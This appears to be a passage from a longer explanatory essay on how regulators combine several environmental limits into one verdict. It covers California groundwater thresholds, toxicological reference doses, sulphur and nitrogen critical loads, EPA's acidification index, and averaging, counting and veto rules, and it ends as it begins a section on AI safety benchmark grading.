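Tulare Lake's first plan had no water-quality thresholds of its own. The agencies relied on other regulators' programmes, but the Department replied that those programmes weren't responsible for setting thresholds under the Act. The revised plan set numeric thresholds for seven of the eight main pollutants, but the shallowest aquifer had no suitable monitoring wells for checking them.

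The agencies also postponed revising the storage threshold until 2025 and didn't discuss how lower groundwater would affect connected rivers. For subsidence, they described the undesirable result as damage to important infrastructure that would be "economically unfeasible" to repair. They didn't say how expensive repairs would have to be to count as unfeasible, so nobody can test whether a threshold prevents such damage.

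The agencies also expected the groundwater-level and storage thresholds to eventually control subsidence, so they set no new subsidence objectives. The Department called this "circular referencing", because the plan tied its objectives back to the subsidence criteria. It also noted that the agencies weren't formally using groundwater level as a proxy, which would have required evidence that the proxy worked.

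A plan can fail the state's review if it lacks a threshold for an indicator. If the plan passes, no measurement can breach the missing threshold, so the basin will appear to be doing better than one whose managers set a demanding limit and failed to meet it.

### Limits of unequal strictness

Two limits are unequally strict if one stops the activity at a mild harm and the other allows a harm that people would consider much worse. Under the worst-of rule, an overly strict limit restricts the whole activity, and a lax one may never bind. European countries have a related problem when they try to make a water quality grade mean the same thing on both sides of a border.

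It is hard to prove that limits on different harms are unequally strict, because no measurement can establish whether 650 dry wells are as unreasonable as a foot of land sinking. All six indicators share the same written standard, "significant and unreasonable," but local agencies can apply it leniently to one harm and strictly to another.

An outside benchmark sometimes shows that a limit is too loose. The agencies at Tulare Lake had agreed with the managers of the California Aqueduct, a canal that carries water south through the state, to limit sinking along it to 0.2 feet over 20 years. At eight monitoring sites, the revised plan appeared to allow between 0.7 and 1.9 feet, or roughly three to ten times as much. The plan defined an undesirable result for subsidence as 36 inches in three years, or a foot a year, which is 100 times the annual rate in the aqueduct agreement. Because the plan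 was supposed to protect the aqueduct too, it needed a tighter limit there than might be reasonable under an empty field.

Comparing limits by their physical effects can also help. At Tulare Lake, pumping from the deepest aquifer is probably the main cause of sinking. The groundwater-level thresholds for that aquifer were on average 169 feet below the historical lows. Under the state's guide, permanent sinking may resume once groundwater falls below its historical low. By that test, the land could sink for a long time before groundwater reached the thresholds, so they could not provide early warning of subsidence.

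The Department declared the revised plan inadequate in March 2023, and the Board put Tulare Lake on probation in April 2024. An engineer working with the local agencies said at the hearing that they had finished about 90% of another revision and had already acted on several of the state's recommendations, Courthouse News reported. By that September, a county judge had blocked the fees and reporting requirements until the courts decided a lawsuit by the Kings County Farm Bureau, according to SJV Water, a local news site.

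In the neighbouring Tule basin, the main dispute was over the balance between two indicators. The California State Water Resources Control Board's *Tule Subbasin Probationary Hearing Final Staff Report* (2024) identified deficiencies in the 2022 plans on groundwater levels, subsidence, water quality and connected surface water. It cited a state analysis that found more than 550 household wells could go dry if recent drought conditions returned. Local managers submitted new plans in August 2024. The Board's staff praised these plans for protecting household wells much better, but thought they still allowed too much subsidence.

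The sinking had already damaged a canal that supplies a million acres of farmland and more than 250,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California puts another farm area on groundwater probation* (2024). The Board voted unanimously for probation that September, despite the progress on wells. Its staff had recommended that anyone pumping more than 500 acre-feet a year (enough to cover 500 acres a foot deep) measure the water from their non-domestic wells with meters or a specified alternative method. Where sinking threatened the canal, the staff recommended meters, with no alternative method and no 500 acre-foot minimum.

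## Finding which limit binds

Once each indicator has its own limit, the regulator can look for the one that binds. If only one quantity can be adjusted, the binding limit is the one that allows the least of that quantity. These allowances are estimates, though, and some include much larger safety margins than others. If two quantities can be adjusted, the binding limit can also depend on how the activity combines them.

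### The critical effect

Many toxic chemicals harm more than one organ, but the regulator can control only one thing, the dose people take in. For each effect, toxicologists choose a *point of departure*, the dose from which they work out a safe level. It may be the highest dose at which they saw no significant harm, usually in animals, or a *benchmark dose*, at which a statistical model predicts a chosen amount of harm, such as liver damage in an extra 10% of animals. The US National Academies, in a 2014 review of EPA's methods, described the benchmark dose as the preferred approach because it makes more use of the data on how harm rises with dose.

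The toxicologists then divide the point of departure by the uncertainty factors:

reference dose = point of departure ÷ (U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ)

EPA bases its reference levels for PFAS on a safe daily dose called the *reference dose*, which is meant to protect sensitive groups too. The *critical effect* is the effect that determines this dose. EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* defines the critical effect as the "most sensitive and relevant endpoint".

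Suppose a chemical harms the liver, kidneys and thyroid of rats. Toxicologists divide every result by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The kidney study lasted only three months, so they divide that result by a further 10. They divide the thyroid result by a further 3 because some data are missing.

| Organ | Point of departure (mg/kg a day) | Uncertainty factor | Safe dose for that organ (mg/kg a day) |
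|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Kidneys | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Thyroid | 12 | 300 | 0.04 |

The liver reacts at the lowest dose, but the kidneys set the limit. If a longer study confirmed 5 milligrams as the starting point for the kidneys, the extra factor of 10 would no longer apply, and their safe dose would rise from 0.005 to 0.05. The liver's safe dose of 0.02 would then become the overall limit, which would be four times as high as before even though the chemical was no less toxic.

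The order of the steps therefore matters. According to a document hosted by FEMA, the US emergency management agency, EPA typically picks the effect that occurs at the lowest dose and then applies the uncertainty factors. In the example, this would select the liver and allow a dose four times what is safe for the kidneys. Picking the effect first makes no difference if every organ has the same factor, but if the factors differ, the regulator has to calculate a safe dose for each organ to find which one binds.

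It is unclear whether the kidney limit should bind. Toxicologists add the factor because a longer study might show damage at much lower doses. But the toxicologist Chiu (2020) points out that nobody knows how cautious a reference dose is or what fraction of the population it protects, and that every factor makes it more cautious. The 0.005 may therefore protect the kidneys much better than the 0.02 protects the liver. Choosing the smallest number selects the organ with the most cautious estimate, which may not be the most vulnerable organ.

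Comparing the organs at least shows where more research could raise the limit. Here, only better evidence about the kidneys could do that. Even a very reassuring new thyroid study would leave the limit at 0.005, although an alarming one could lower it.

### When preventing the first effect is not enough

A regulator who relies on the critical effect assumes that a dose low enough to prevent it will also prevent all other harmful effects. This is true if every effect has a threshold, harm never decreases as the dose rises, and researchers have found the effect that occurs at the lowest dose in people, but each of these conditions can fail.

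Some cancers may have no threshold. EPA uses reference doses for effects that it knows or assumes to have a nonlinear, possibly threshold, relationship with dose. For cancer, it often estimates how much the risk rises with each unit of dose. If the risk rose by 0.1 for each milligram per kilogram a day, the dose of 0.005 that protects the kidneys would still carry a lifetime cancer risk of 5 in 10,000. The regulator would need a separate limit on cancer risk, which might bind first.

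Less of a substance isn't always safer. People need some zinc and selenium, so a limit low enough to rule out every sign of poisoning could leave some people deficient.

The most sensitive effect may also be one that nobody has looked for, or one that the test animals don't develop. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the 1950s, seemed very safe partly because even huge doses did not kill rats and mice. It caused severe limb defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. A reference dose based on harm to adult rats would have been far too high.

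Timing is a problem even when the limit is based on the right critical effect. A woman's average dose over a year could be below the limit while her dose during a few weeks of pregnancy was well above it. She may also be taking in other chemicals whose effects add to those of the first, so doses that are safe separately may not be safe together.

### Two pollutants and two limits

With two levers, the binding limit can change even if the science and the limits stay the same. Sulphur and nitrogen from power stations, vehicles and farms fall back to the ground in rain, gases and particles, which is called *deposition*. Both pollutants can make soils and lakes more acidic. Nitrogen is also a fertiliser, and too much of it lets fast-growing grasses crowd out other plants. The two indicators are acidity and excess nutrients. Regulators control emissions, not deposition, but if we assume they control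 deposition directly, the two levers are sulphur deposition and nitrogen deposition.

European and North American countries work on the problem together under the UNECE Air Convention, a 1979 treaty on cross-border air pollution. Their scientists estimate *critical loads*, the most deposition that, as far as anyone knows, an ecosystem can receive over the long term without significant harm. The methods are in the German Environment Agency's *Manual on Methodologies and Criteria for Modelling and Mapping Critical Loads* (2024). The unit is equivalents per hectare per year (eq/ha/yr), where equivalents measure how much acid a pollutant can produce. A thousand equivalents is about 16 kilograms of sulphur or 14 kilograms of nitrogen.

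Three numbers define the acidity boundary, which separates the combinations of sulphur and nitrogen that the ecosystem can neutralise from those it can't:

- *Maximum sulphur* is the most sulphur it can receive when nitrogen adds no acid.
- *Minimum nitrogen* is the amount that plants and soil absorb, so nitrogen adds acid only above this point.
- *Maximum nitrogen* is the most nitrogen it can receive if there is no sulphur at all.

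Between minimum and maximum nitrogen, the sulphur allowance falls in a straight line to zero:

allowed sulphur = maximum sulphur × (maximum nitrogen − nitrogen deposition) ÷ (maximum nitrogen − minimum nitrogen)

The nutrient limit is simpler. It caps nitrogen at a fixed amount, called *nutrient nitrogen*, however much sulphur there is.

Suppose an ecosystem has, in eq/ha/yr, a maximum sulphur of 1,000, a minimum nitrogen of 300, a maximum nitrogen of 2,000 and a nutrient nitrogen of 900. If nitrogen deposition is 800, the acidity boundary allows sulphur deposition of up to 1,000 × 1,200 ÷ 1,700, or about 706. The table shows four combinations of sulphur and nitrogen deposition in the same units.

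| Nitrogen | Sulphur | Sulphur allowed by acidity boundary | Limits broken | Ways to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 706 | Neither | No cut needed |
| 1,100 | 400 | 529 | Nutrient | Cut nitrogen by 200 |
| 800 | 800 | 706 | Acidity | Cut sulphur by 94, or nitrogen by 160, or some of both |
| 1,100 | 800 | 529 | Both | Cut nitrogen by 200 and sulphur by 153, or nitrogen alone by 460 |

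The acidity boundary includes an exchange rate between nitrogen and sulphur. Above 300 equivalents of nitrogen, every further 1.7 use up the allowance for one of sulphur. Nitrogen counts for less because soil bacteria turn some of it back into gas. Scientists can estimate this rate because both pollutants contribute to the same harm. The rate doesn't apply to the nutrient limit, because cutting sulphur can't make up for too much nitrogen.

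If the mix of pollutants stays the same, there is again effectively only one quantity to control, and the ecosystem has a single binding limit. With equal amounts of sulphur and nitrogen, deposition reaches the acidity boundary at about 741 of each, while nitrogen is still below its nutrient limit of 900. With half as much sulphur as nitrogen, nitrogen reaches 900 first, since it would not reach the acidity boundary until about 1,081. The two limits meet at 900 of nitrogen and about 647 of sulphur. Acidity therefore binds when there is more than about 72% as much sulphur as nitrogen, and the nutrient limit binds when there is less.

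So the most protective indicator depends on the mix, and the mix can change. According to EPA's *Final Revisions to the Secondary National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2012), levels of nitrogen oxides in US air had fallen by more than 50% since 1980, and levels of sulphur oxides by more than 80%. If nitrogen and sulphur deposition in the example each started at 2,000 and fell by 50% and 80% respectively, they would end at 1,000 and 400. Deposition would break both limits at the start, but only the nutrient limit at the end. A regulator who had identified acidity as the binding limit and stopped checking nutrients would wrongly conclude that no further cuts were needed.

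She can also simplify the problem by treating one pollutant as fixed. If she expects nitrogen to stay at 800, the sulphur limit is 706. The convention's scientists call this a *conditional critical load*, and it is valid only while nitrogen stays at 800. The German Environment Agency warns against applying both pollutants' conditional loads at once. With 800 of each, the conditional load is 706 for sulphur and 640 for nitrogen. Meeting either one satisfies the acidity boundary, so meeting both cuts pollution more than necessary.

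The size of a breach is also ambiguous when there are several ways to end it. The convention's scientists take the shortest line from the current deposition to the boundary and add up the cuts along it. With 800 of each pollutant, this means cutting sulphur by about 70 and nitrogen by about 41, a total of 111. Cutting sulphur alone would take only 94, because the shortest line doesn't always give the smallest total cut, and it may not give the cheapest one either. The limits define which combinations are acceptable, and the regulator needs another criterion, such as cost, to choose among them. She can always find an acceptable combination here because cutting either pollutant never worsens acidity or excess nutrients, but in some other cases the limits can't all be met at once.

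### Protecting a percentage of ecosystems

A limit often has to cover many places, and a peat bog may tolerate much less nitrogen than the forest next to it. Protecting every ecosystem in an area means keeping nitrogen deposition below the smallest critical load among them, which is the worst-of rule applied to places. One unusual bog, or one bad estimate, could then set the limit for a whole region.

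The convention's scientists avoid this by listing the critical loads in an area from smallest to largest and weighting each by the size of its ecosystem. They can then set the limit at a low percentile, such as the 5th, which protects 95% of the ecosystem area. If an area has 20 ecosystems of equal size and the two smallest critical loads are 200 and 450, protecting all of them requires a limit of 200, while protecting 95% of them allows a limit of 450.

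With two pollutants, it may not be possible to rank the ecosystems from most to least sensitive. One might tolerate a lot of sulphur but little nitrogen, while its neighbour tolerates a lot of nitrogen but little sulphur. The scientists therefore fix the ratio of sulphur to nitrogen, find the highest total deposition that would still protect the chosen percentage of ecosystems, and repeat this for many other ratios. Joining the results gives a boundary for the whole area, called a *protection isoline*. Different ecosystems may determine different parts of it.

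Setting the limit at a percentile that protects 95% of places makes it less affected by outliers, but leaves the most sensitive 5% unprotected, and these could include the only bog in the region. The thresholds at Tulare Lake, which local agencies said would protect 90% of certain wells, raised a similar problem because the shallowest wells run dry first.

The percentile also doesn't show how badly the other ecosystems are doing. When countries negotiated a sulphur protocol in 1994, they compared deposition in each area with the 5th percentile of critical loads there and agreed to close the gap by a fixed percentage. In an illustration from the German Environment Agency, two areas have the same 5th percentile, but closing 60% of the gap improves ecosystem protection by 55% in one and only 22% in the other. The difference comes from the critical loads above the 5th percentile, which the calculation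 leaves out.

For a 1999 protocol, the convention's experts instead multiplied the excess deposition in each ecosystem by the ecosystem's area and added up the results. This method counts every exceeded critical load, but it treats an excess of 1,000 on one hectare as equal to an excess of 100 on ten hectares. That is reasonable only if damage rises in proportion to the excess.

### One standard for two pollutants

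In the United States, EPA tried to turn the acidity boundary into a national air quality standard. It already had separate *secondary standards* for nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide, which protected plants from direct damage by the gases. Secondary standards protect crops, wildlife and other aspects of public welfare, while primary standards protect health. In its 2012 review, EPA concluded that the existing secondary standards didn't protect lakes and streams from acid deposition.

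EPA's *Secondary National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Oxides of Nitrogen and Sulfur* (2012) describes the alternative that its staff designed, the *aquatic acidification index*. It estimates a lake's long-term ability to neutralise acid from the amounts of both pollutants in the air:

AAI = F₁ − F₂ − F₃ × nitrogen oxides − F₄ × sulphur oxides

F₁ is the natural ability of a region's waters to neutralise acid, and F₂ is the effect of ammonia and related compounds. F₃ and F₄ convert concentrations in the air into acid in the water. The result is in microequivalents per litre. Higher values are better, so the standard would have been a minimum.

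Suppose the minimum is 50 and a region's four factors are 150, 20, 10 and 20. Air with 4 micrograms of nitrogen oxides and 2 of sulphur oxides per cubic metre scores 150 − 20 − 40 − 40 = 50 and just passes. If nitrogen oxides fell to 2, sulphur oxides could rise to 3. Two separate limits can't reproduce this trade-off. Limits of 4 and 3 would permit both at once, which scores only 30, while limits of 4 and 2 would forbid the combination of 2 and 3, even though it is just as safe for the lake.

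The country would have had one minimum score, but each of 84 ecological regions would have had its own factors. The staff classed 22 regions as acid-sensitive and suggested using a critical load there that would protect between 70% and 90% of water bodies, compared with 50% elsewhere. They recommended a minimum score between 20 and 75. EPA's scientific advisers thought the minimum score and the percentage had to be considered together. Bringing 90% of lakes up to a score of 20 isn't clearly more or less protective than bringing 70% up to 75.

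The advisers supported the design, and EPA agreed that the science behind it was strong but had doubts about the numbers. EPA had few measurements of pollutants settling out of dry air, and its estimates of ammonia deposition were poor. F₁ depended partly on how quickly rocks and soils had released acid-neutralising minerals before industrial times, which nobody can now observe. Data on lakes in the West were sparse, and the advisers worried that the available samples might over-represent sensitive waters.

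US law requires a secondary standard to be neither more nor less stringent than necessary. When EPA proposed not to adopt the index, it argued that it couldn't tell how much protection a given score and percentage would provide, or whether to adjust them up or down to allow for the uncertainty. It decided to first collect more data through a pilot programme. The final 2012 rule kept the existing limits.

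Industry groups agreed that the index was too uncertain. Environmental groups replied that EPA couldn't use uncertainty to justify keeping standards it had already found inadequate. That objection has some merit, because the old limits, which EPA had designed to prevent damage to leaves, also gave lakes an unknown level of protection. But a court could reasonably ask EPA why it had chosen a score of 50 over 30, and EPA said it had no reasoned way to choose between them.

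Environmentalists challenged the decision in court. Judge Randolph (2014), writing for a federal appeals court, noted that EPA had concluded it needed further studies before it could set a joint standard. The court upheld the delay, citing doubts about the accuracy of the index, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Center for Biological Diversity v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014).

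EPA finished its next review in December 2024. Its *Final Decision* (2024) replaced the secondary standard for sulphur dioxide, which had been 500 parts per billion over three hours, with an annual average of 10 parts per billion, averaged over three years. It left the standards for nitrogen oxides and particles unchanged. The rule took effect on 27 January 2025 and was the first time EPA had set air quality standards to protect ecosystems from deposition. E&E News' *EPA dodges clampdown with first-ever air deposition standards* reported that it fell well short of what most of the agency's advisory panel had recommended.

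A limit on sulphur alone is much easier to enforce than the index, but how well it controls acidity depends on nitrogen. In the critical-load example, a sulphur limit of 706 would be right if nitrogen deposition were 800. If nitrogen deposition rose to 1,100, the ecosystem could tolerate only 529 of sulphur, and the nitrogen would also exceed the nutrient limit.

The index would not have dealt with excess nutrients either. A draft of EPA's *Policy Assessment for the Review of the Secondary National Ambient Air Quality* (2011) acknowledged that a standard for acidity in lakes and streams probably wouldn't specifically protect against nutrient enrichment, although cutting the pollutants would help somewhat. An ecosystem that received 1,100 units of nitrogen and 400 of sulphur could pass an acidity test and still have far too much nitrogen.

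## Choosing the rule that combines the indicators

A regulator often has to give one verdict on a place that does well on some indicators and badly on others. Suppose she tests two rivers for copper, zinc, nitrate and ammonia, and writes each result as a share of its limit. River A scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 1.3, so it is over the limit for ammonia but far below the other three. River B scores 0.9 on all four, so it is close to every limit but over none.

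| Rule | River A | River B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-of: the highest ratio must not exceed 1 | 1.3, fails | 0.9, passes |
| Arithmetic mean must not exceed 1 | 0.5, passes | 0.9, passes |
| Geometric mean must not exceed 1 | 0.35, passes | 0.9, passes |
| Counting: fail at one breach | 1 breach, fails | 0 breaches, passes |
| Counting: fail at two breaches | 1 breach, passes | 0 breaches, passes |
| Three of four must pass, and none may exceed its limit by more than 0.2 | Ammonia is 0.3 over, fails | Passes |

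River B passes under every rule, but whether river A passes depends on the rule. The choice of rule also determines which river is rated in better condition. A ranks ahead of B under both means but behind it under the worst-of rule.

### Two kinds of average

Under the arithmetic mean, river A's low copper, zinc and nitrate make up for its ammonia. Its ammonia could rise to 3.3 times the limit before the mean reached 1.

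Ranking A ahead of B is defensible, though. If each harm is proportional to its ratio and all four matter equally, B suffers 3.6 units of harm and A only 2. Under the worst-of rule, this difference doesn't count, because a pollutant at 90% of its limit is as acceptable as one at 10%.

The ranking changes if harm grows much faster than the ratio. To allow for this, the regulator can raise each ratio to a power, average the results and take the matching root. With a power of 3, river A scores 0.82 and still ranks better than B. With a power of 4 it scores 0.92 and ranks worse, and with a power of 6 it scores 1.03 and fails. The higher the power, the closer the score gets to the largest ratio, so the worst-of rule is the extreme case of these averages.

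The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratios, has a reputation for penalizing uneven results. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list this among its advantages and give the Human Development Index as an example. That index combines health, education and income, and higher scores are better. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an arithmetic mean of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

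For pollution, where lower is better, the geometric mean has the opposite effect, because one very low ratio pulls it down. A river with ratios of 0.01, 3, 3 and 3 has a geometric mean of 0.72, so it passes even though three pollutants are at triple their limits. Inverting the ratios so that higher is better doesn't change the ranking.

### When a change of unit reverses the ranking

The rivers' results were already ratios, so their units had cancelled out. Averaging raw measurements is riskier. In *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) call a statement *meaningful* if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice such as the unit. Saying that one day is twice as hot as another is not meaningful, because 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.7 and 4.4.

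In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, the economist Heinz Welsch applies this test to environmental indices, using Dutch figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The table shows how recording phosphorus in units of 100 tonnes instead of kilotons affects the two means.

| Index | 1980 | 1985 | Pollution |
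|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, phosphorus in kilotons | 258 | 255 | Fell |
| Arithmetic mean, phosphorus in hundreds of tonnes | 1,635 | 1,650 | Rose |
| Geometric mean, phosphorus in kilotons | 253.5 | 249.0 | Fell |
| Geometric mean, phosphorus in hundreds of tonnes | 801.6 | 787.4 | Fell |

Using the smaller unit multiplies the phosphorus figures by ten, so the rise of 4 becomes a rise of 40 and outweighs the fall of 10 in sulphur dioxide. With the geometric mean, the same change of unit multiplies both years' results by the square root of ten, so their order stays the same.

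Ebert and Welsch (2004) worked out in *Meaningful environmental indices* which indices pass this test in general. They required an index to respond smoothly to the indicators and to move in the right direction when one of them changes. Which indices pass depends on whether each indicator has a natural zero, as a weight does and a Celsius temperature doesn't, and on whether the indicators share a unit.

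| Indicators | Example | Meaningful indices |
|---|---|---|
| Natural zero, separate units | Loads of different pollutants | Weighted geometric mean |
| Natural zero, shared unit | Several pollutants, all in tonnes | Many, including both means |
| Arbitrary zeros, shared unit | Water levels in feet, each measured from its own reference point | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Arbitrary zeros, separate units | Water temperature and groundwater height | None that uses more than one indicator |
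| A mixture of the first and last rows | A pollutant load and water temperature | None that uses more than one indicator |

In the last two rows, the only index that passes the test ranks every situation by the same single indicator. Ebert and Welsch call such an index "dictatorial". Under the worst-of rule, by contrast, the deciding indicator can be ammonia one year and copper the next. Welsch points out that some water quality indices in use nevertheless combine temperature with pollutant loads.

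These results favour the geometric mean for pollutants, but an index can pass the unit test without being protective. Welsch considers the geometric mean relatively prudent because it limits how far one indicator can make up for another, which is right only for indicators where higher is better. For pollutant loads, it is less prudent than the arithmetic mean. Halving the copper always makes up for doubling the ammonia, however high the ammonia already is. With the arithmetic mean of four ratios, the river fails if the ammonia ratio is above 4, whatever the other three are.

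The Dutch researcher Adriaanse divided each of several environmental problems by a target and added up the results, much as the hazard index does with chemicals. The targets or limits in such a sum determine how much each problem counts relative to the others. With limits of 100 kilograms for sulphur dioxide and 100 kilotons for phosphorus, the Dutch total falls from 5.16 to 5.10. With a phosphorus limit of 30 kilotons, it rises from 12.3 to about 12.33. A regulator who tightens the phosphorus limit to protect lakes therefore also gives phosphorus more weight relative to sulphur, perhaps without noticing.

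### Passing a limit is not the same as comparing grades

Ebert and Welsch's restrictions apply to rankings. They don't affect a pass-or-fail test that checks each indicator against its own limit, because changing an indicator's unit converts its limit too, and the regulator doesn't have to compare the indicators with each other.

Asking which indicator is *worst* does require a comparison. If the temperature limit is 28°C and the river is at 25°C, it has reached 89% of its limit. In Fahrenheit the figures are 82.4 and 77, or 93%. With ammonia at 91% of its limit, ammonia is the worst indicator in Celsius and temperature is the worst in Fahrenheit. Both pass either way. (The wastewater plant avoided this problem because the shares compared how much discharge each limit allowed, and discharge has a natural zero.)

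Grades raise the same difficulty. If a regulator grades each indicator from "poor" to "excellent" and gives a river the lowest of those grades, "poor" for copper has to be about as bad as "poor" for nitrate. If the boundaries for copper are stricter, copper will determine the river's grade more often without doing more harm. European water law combines grades this way, so regulators there need to make each grade represent about the same harm for every indicator.

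Averaging grades requires even more, because grades only rank results, and a regulator may number them in any way that preserves their order. If "poor" is 1, "very good" is 4 and "excellent" is 5, a river graded "excellent" on two indicators and "poor" on a third averages 3.7, below a river graded "very good" on all three, which averages 4. If "excellent" is 10 instead, the first river averages 7 and ranks higher. Roberts and colleagues note that medians don't have this problem. The first river's median is "excellent" under either numbering, but it would be the same however bad the third result was.

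The US Air Quality Index shows how much work it takes to make grades comparable. EPA converts the concentration of each major pollutant into a score from 0 to 500 and reports the highest. To do this, it uses a table of breakpoints that matches concentrations to scores, and interpolates linearly between them. A score of 100 generally corresponds to the pollutant's short-term national health standard. Under the breakpoints EPA adopted in 2024, fine particles at 40 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over 24 hours, score 112, and ozone at 65 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours, scores 84. With these two readings, the index is 112, which EPA labels "unhealthy for sensitive groups".

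Checking whether any score is above 100 is close to a pass-or-fail test. But ranking an ozone score of 160 above a particle score of 140 makes sense only if EPA has matched the two pollutants' health effects at those scores. The agency can try, since both pollutants damage the lungs and heart. Matching ozone with light pollution would be harder.

Reporting only the highest score also hides the other scores. If particles score 140 and every other pollutant scores 10, the index is 140. It is still 140 if ozone rises to 140 too, although breathing high levels of both is probably worse.

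### Counting breaches

A counting rule can combine indicators that have nothing in common, as long as each has a limit. In 2011, the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster published a widely used version for measuring poverty. It has two kinds of cutoff. The first is the level below which a person falls short on an indicator, such as schooling or clean water. The second is the number of shortfalls that makes a person poor, which can range from one to all of them. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses this method with ten weighted indicators, and counts people as poor if their shortfalls make up at least a third of the total weight.

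Applied to the two rivers, "any" is the worst-of rule and fails river A. A cutoff of two or more passes it.

Alkire and Foster's method also summarises a whole population, and it works for rivers too. Suppose a region has ten rivers, each with four limits, and counts a river as degraded if it breaches at least two. If four rivers are degraded and they breach three limits on average, the region's score is the share of rivers that are degraded multiplied by the average share of limits those rivers breach, or 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. If one of the four breaches another limit, the score rises even though the number of degraded rivers stays the same. The calculation uses only passes and fails, so a change of unit can't affect it.

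The regulator still has to decide how much each indicator counts. Weighting them equally is also a choice, and so is how she divides the list of indicators. If she splits copper into dissolved and total copper, one problem can produce two breaches.

The planetary boundaries framework counts how many boundaries have been crossed but sets no cutoff for that count. Earth scientists have proposed nine boundaries, each with one or two measures of its own, for processes such as climate change, biodiversity loss and the thinning of the ozone layer. A 2023 assessment found that people had crossed six of the nine, and a 2025 update added ocean acidification as the seventh. The scientists don't combine the results into an average or total score, so a recovering ozone layer can't make up for a warming climate.

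The count of seven boundaries crossed out of nine doesn't show how far each has been crossed. Carbon dioxide is above 420 parts per million against a boundary of 350, while the oceans had only just crossed their boundary in 2025, yet each counts as one. The count also depends on how the boundaries are grouped. The framework treats nitrogen and phosphorus flows as a single boundary. Both are over their limits, so listing them separately would make the count eight out of ten without any change in the planet's condition.

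### Adding a veto

A plain counting rule treats ammonia at 1.3 times its limit the same as ammonia at 13 times. California's guide for groundwater agencies gives an example of this problem: a single well 800 feet below its threshold. One solution is to follow the majority of the indicators unless one of them is bad enough to override the result.

ELECTRE is a family of methods that the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. In these methods, one option *outranks* another if it does at least as well on indicators that together carry enough weight, and is not worse on any indicator by more than a fixed margin, called the *veto threshold*.

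If the four pollutants have equal weight and three must agree, River A meets the requirement because it does better than River B on copper, zinc and nitrate, but its ammonia is worse by 0.4. With a veto threshold of 0.5, A outranks B. With a threshold of 0.3, the ammonia difference prevents this. B can't outrank A in either case because it does better on only one pollutant, so the stricter veto leaves the rivers unranked. A regulator who needs to know which river to clean up first may find this unhelpful, but it avoids a ranking that the indicators don't support.

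To decide whether a single river passes, she can use a later version, ELECTRE TRI, which compares each option with a fixed profile. Here the profile could be the four limits. River A meets three of them and exceeds the fourth by 0.3, so it passes with a veto threshold of 0.5 and fails with one of 0.2. A veto threshold of zero makes the method the same as the worst-of rule.

The weights in ELECTRE determine how much each pollutant's vote counts, not how many milligrams of copper make up for one of ammonia. The regulator can also set each veto threshold in the pollutant's own unit. But she has to justify the weights, the required majority and the vetoes as well as the limits she already had, and an industry that fails by a narrow margin can dispute any of them.

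Voting can also go round in circles when it compares options in pairs. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants over three periods.

| Period | First pollutant | Second pollutant | Third pollutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants rise between periods 1 and 2, and two rise between periods 2 and 3, so by majority vote conditions worsened both times. But two of the three are lower in period 3 than in period 1, so by the same rule conditions improved overall. Comparing each period with fixed limits avoids this contradiction, because the number of breaches in one period doesn't depend on the other periods.

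### Should a good result make up for a bad one?

Measurement theory can rule out some averages, but it can't determine whether low copper readings *should* make up for too much ammonia. That depends partly on whether the damage can be undone. For example, a Californian agency that let one year's high groundwater make up for a foot of subsidence would be accepting permanent damage in return for a temporary benefit.

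Who is harmed also matters. When the ICRP's effective dose offsets a high dose to the lungs against a low dose to the thyroid, the same worker bears both. At Tulare Lake, farmers with deep wells gained from pumping, while households with shallow wells lost their water. The farmers' gain doesn't compensate the households unless somebody pays the households. If the households have a right to water, even payment may not be enough, because they never agreed to sell it.

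Economists have a similar dispute over sustainability. Under *weak sustainability*, a society may run down its forests and fisheries if it builds up enough machinery and other capital to keep total capital from falling. *Strong sustainability* requires it to maintain natural capital separately. Welsch also describes "ultra-strong sustainability", under which no individual species, mineral or fuel may decline. This applies the worst-of rule to each resource separately, and he points out that it needs no index. He considers it untenable because it would rule out using any non-renewable resource.

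Even strong sustainability has to allow some offsetting, because "natural capital" is a mixture. Welsch suggests grouping pollutants by the problem they cause. A country could then trade ten tons of nitrogen for one of phosphorus, since both over-fertilise water. He also suggests that separate problems, such as over-fertilised water and a damaged ozone layer, need not be added up if people see them as complementary rather than interchangeable.

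The main practical argument for offsetting is cost. Reducing river A's ammonia ratio from 1.3 to 1 might cost as much as halving all four pollutants in river B. Under the worst-of rule, the regulator has to spend the money on A because B already passes. If harm grows in proportion to the ratios, cleaning up B would do six times as much good, because its total would fall by 1.8, compared with 0.3 for A. The regulator could answer that cost should influence where she sets the ammonia limit, and that a limit she waives whenever compliance is expensive isn't binding. That answer works only if she considered cost when she set the limit.

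A single index also has political uses. Boulanger (2008) argues for composite indices of sustainable development that could compete with gross national product, which gets attention partly because it is one number. This is a reasonable argument for publishing an average to show whether the environment is improving, but it doesn't justify letting a factory exceed its ammonia limit whenever the average looks good.

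### How AI safety benchmarks arrive at one grade

AI safety benchmarks test how a model responds to prompts about several kinds of harm, or *hazards*, and their designers usually want one overall result. Three prominent benchmarks have each used a different rule to combine the results for each hazard.

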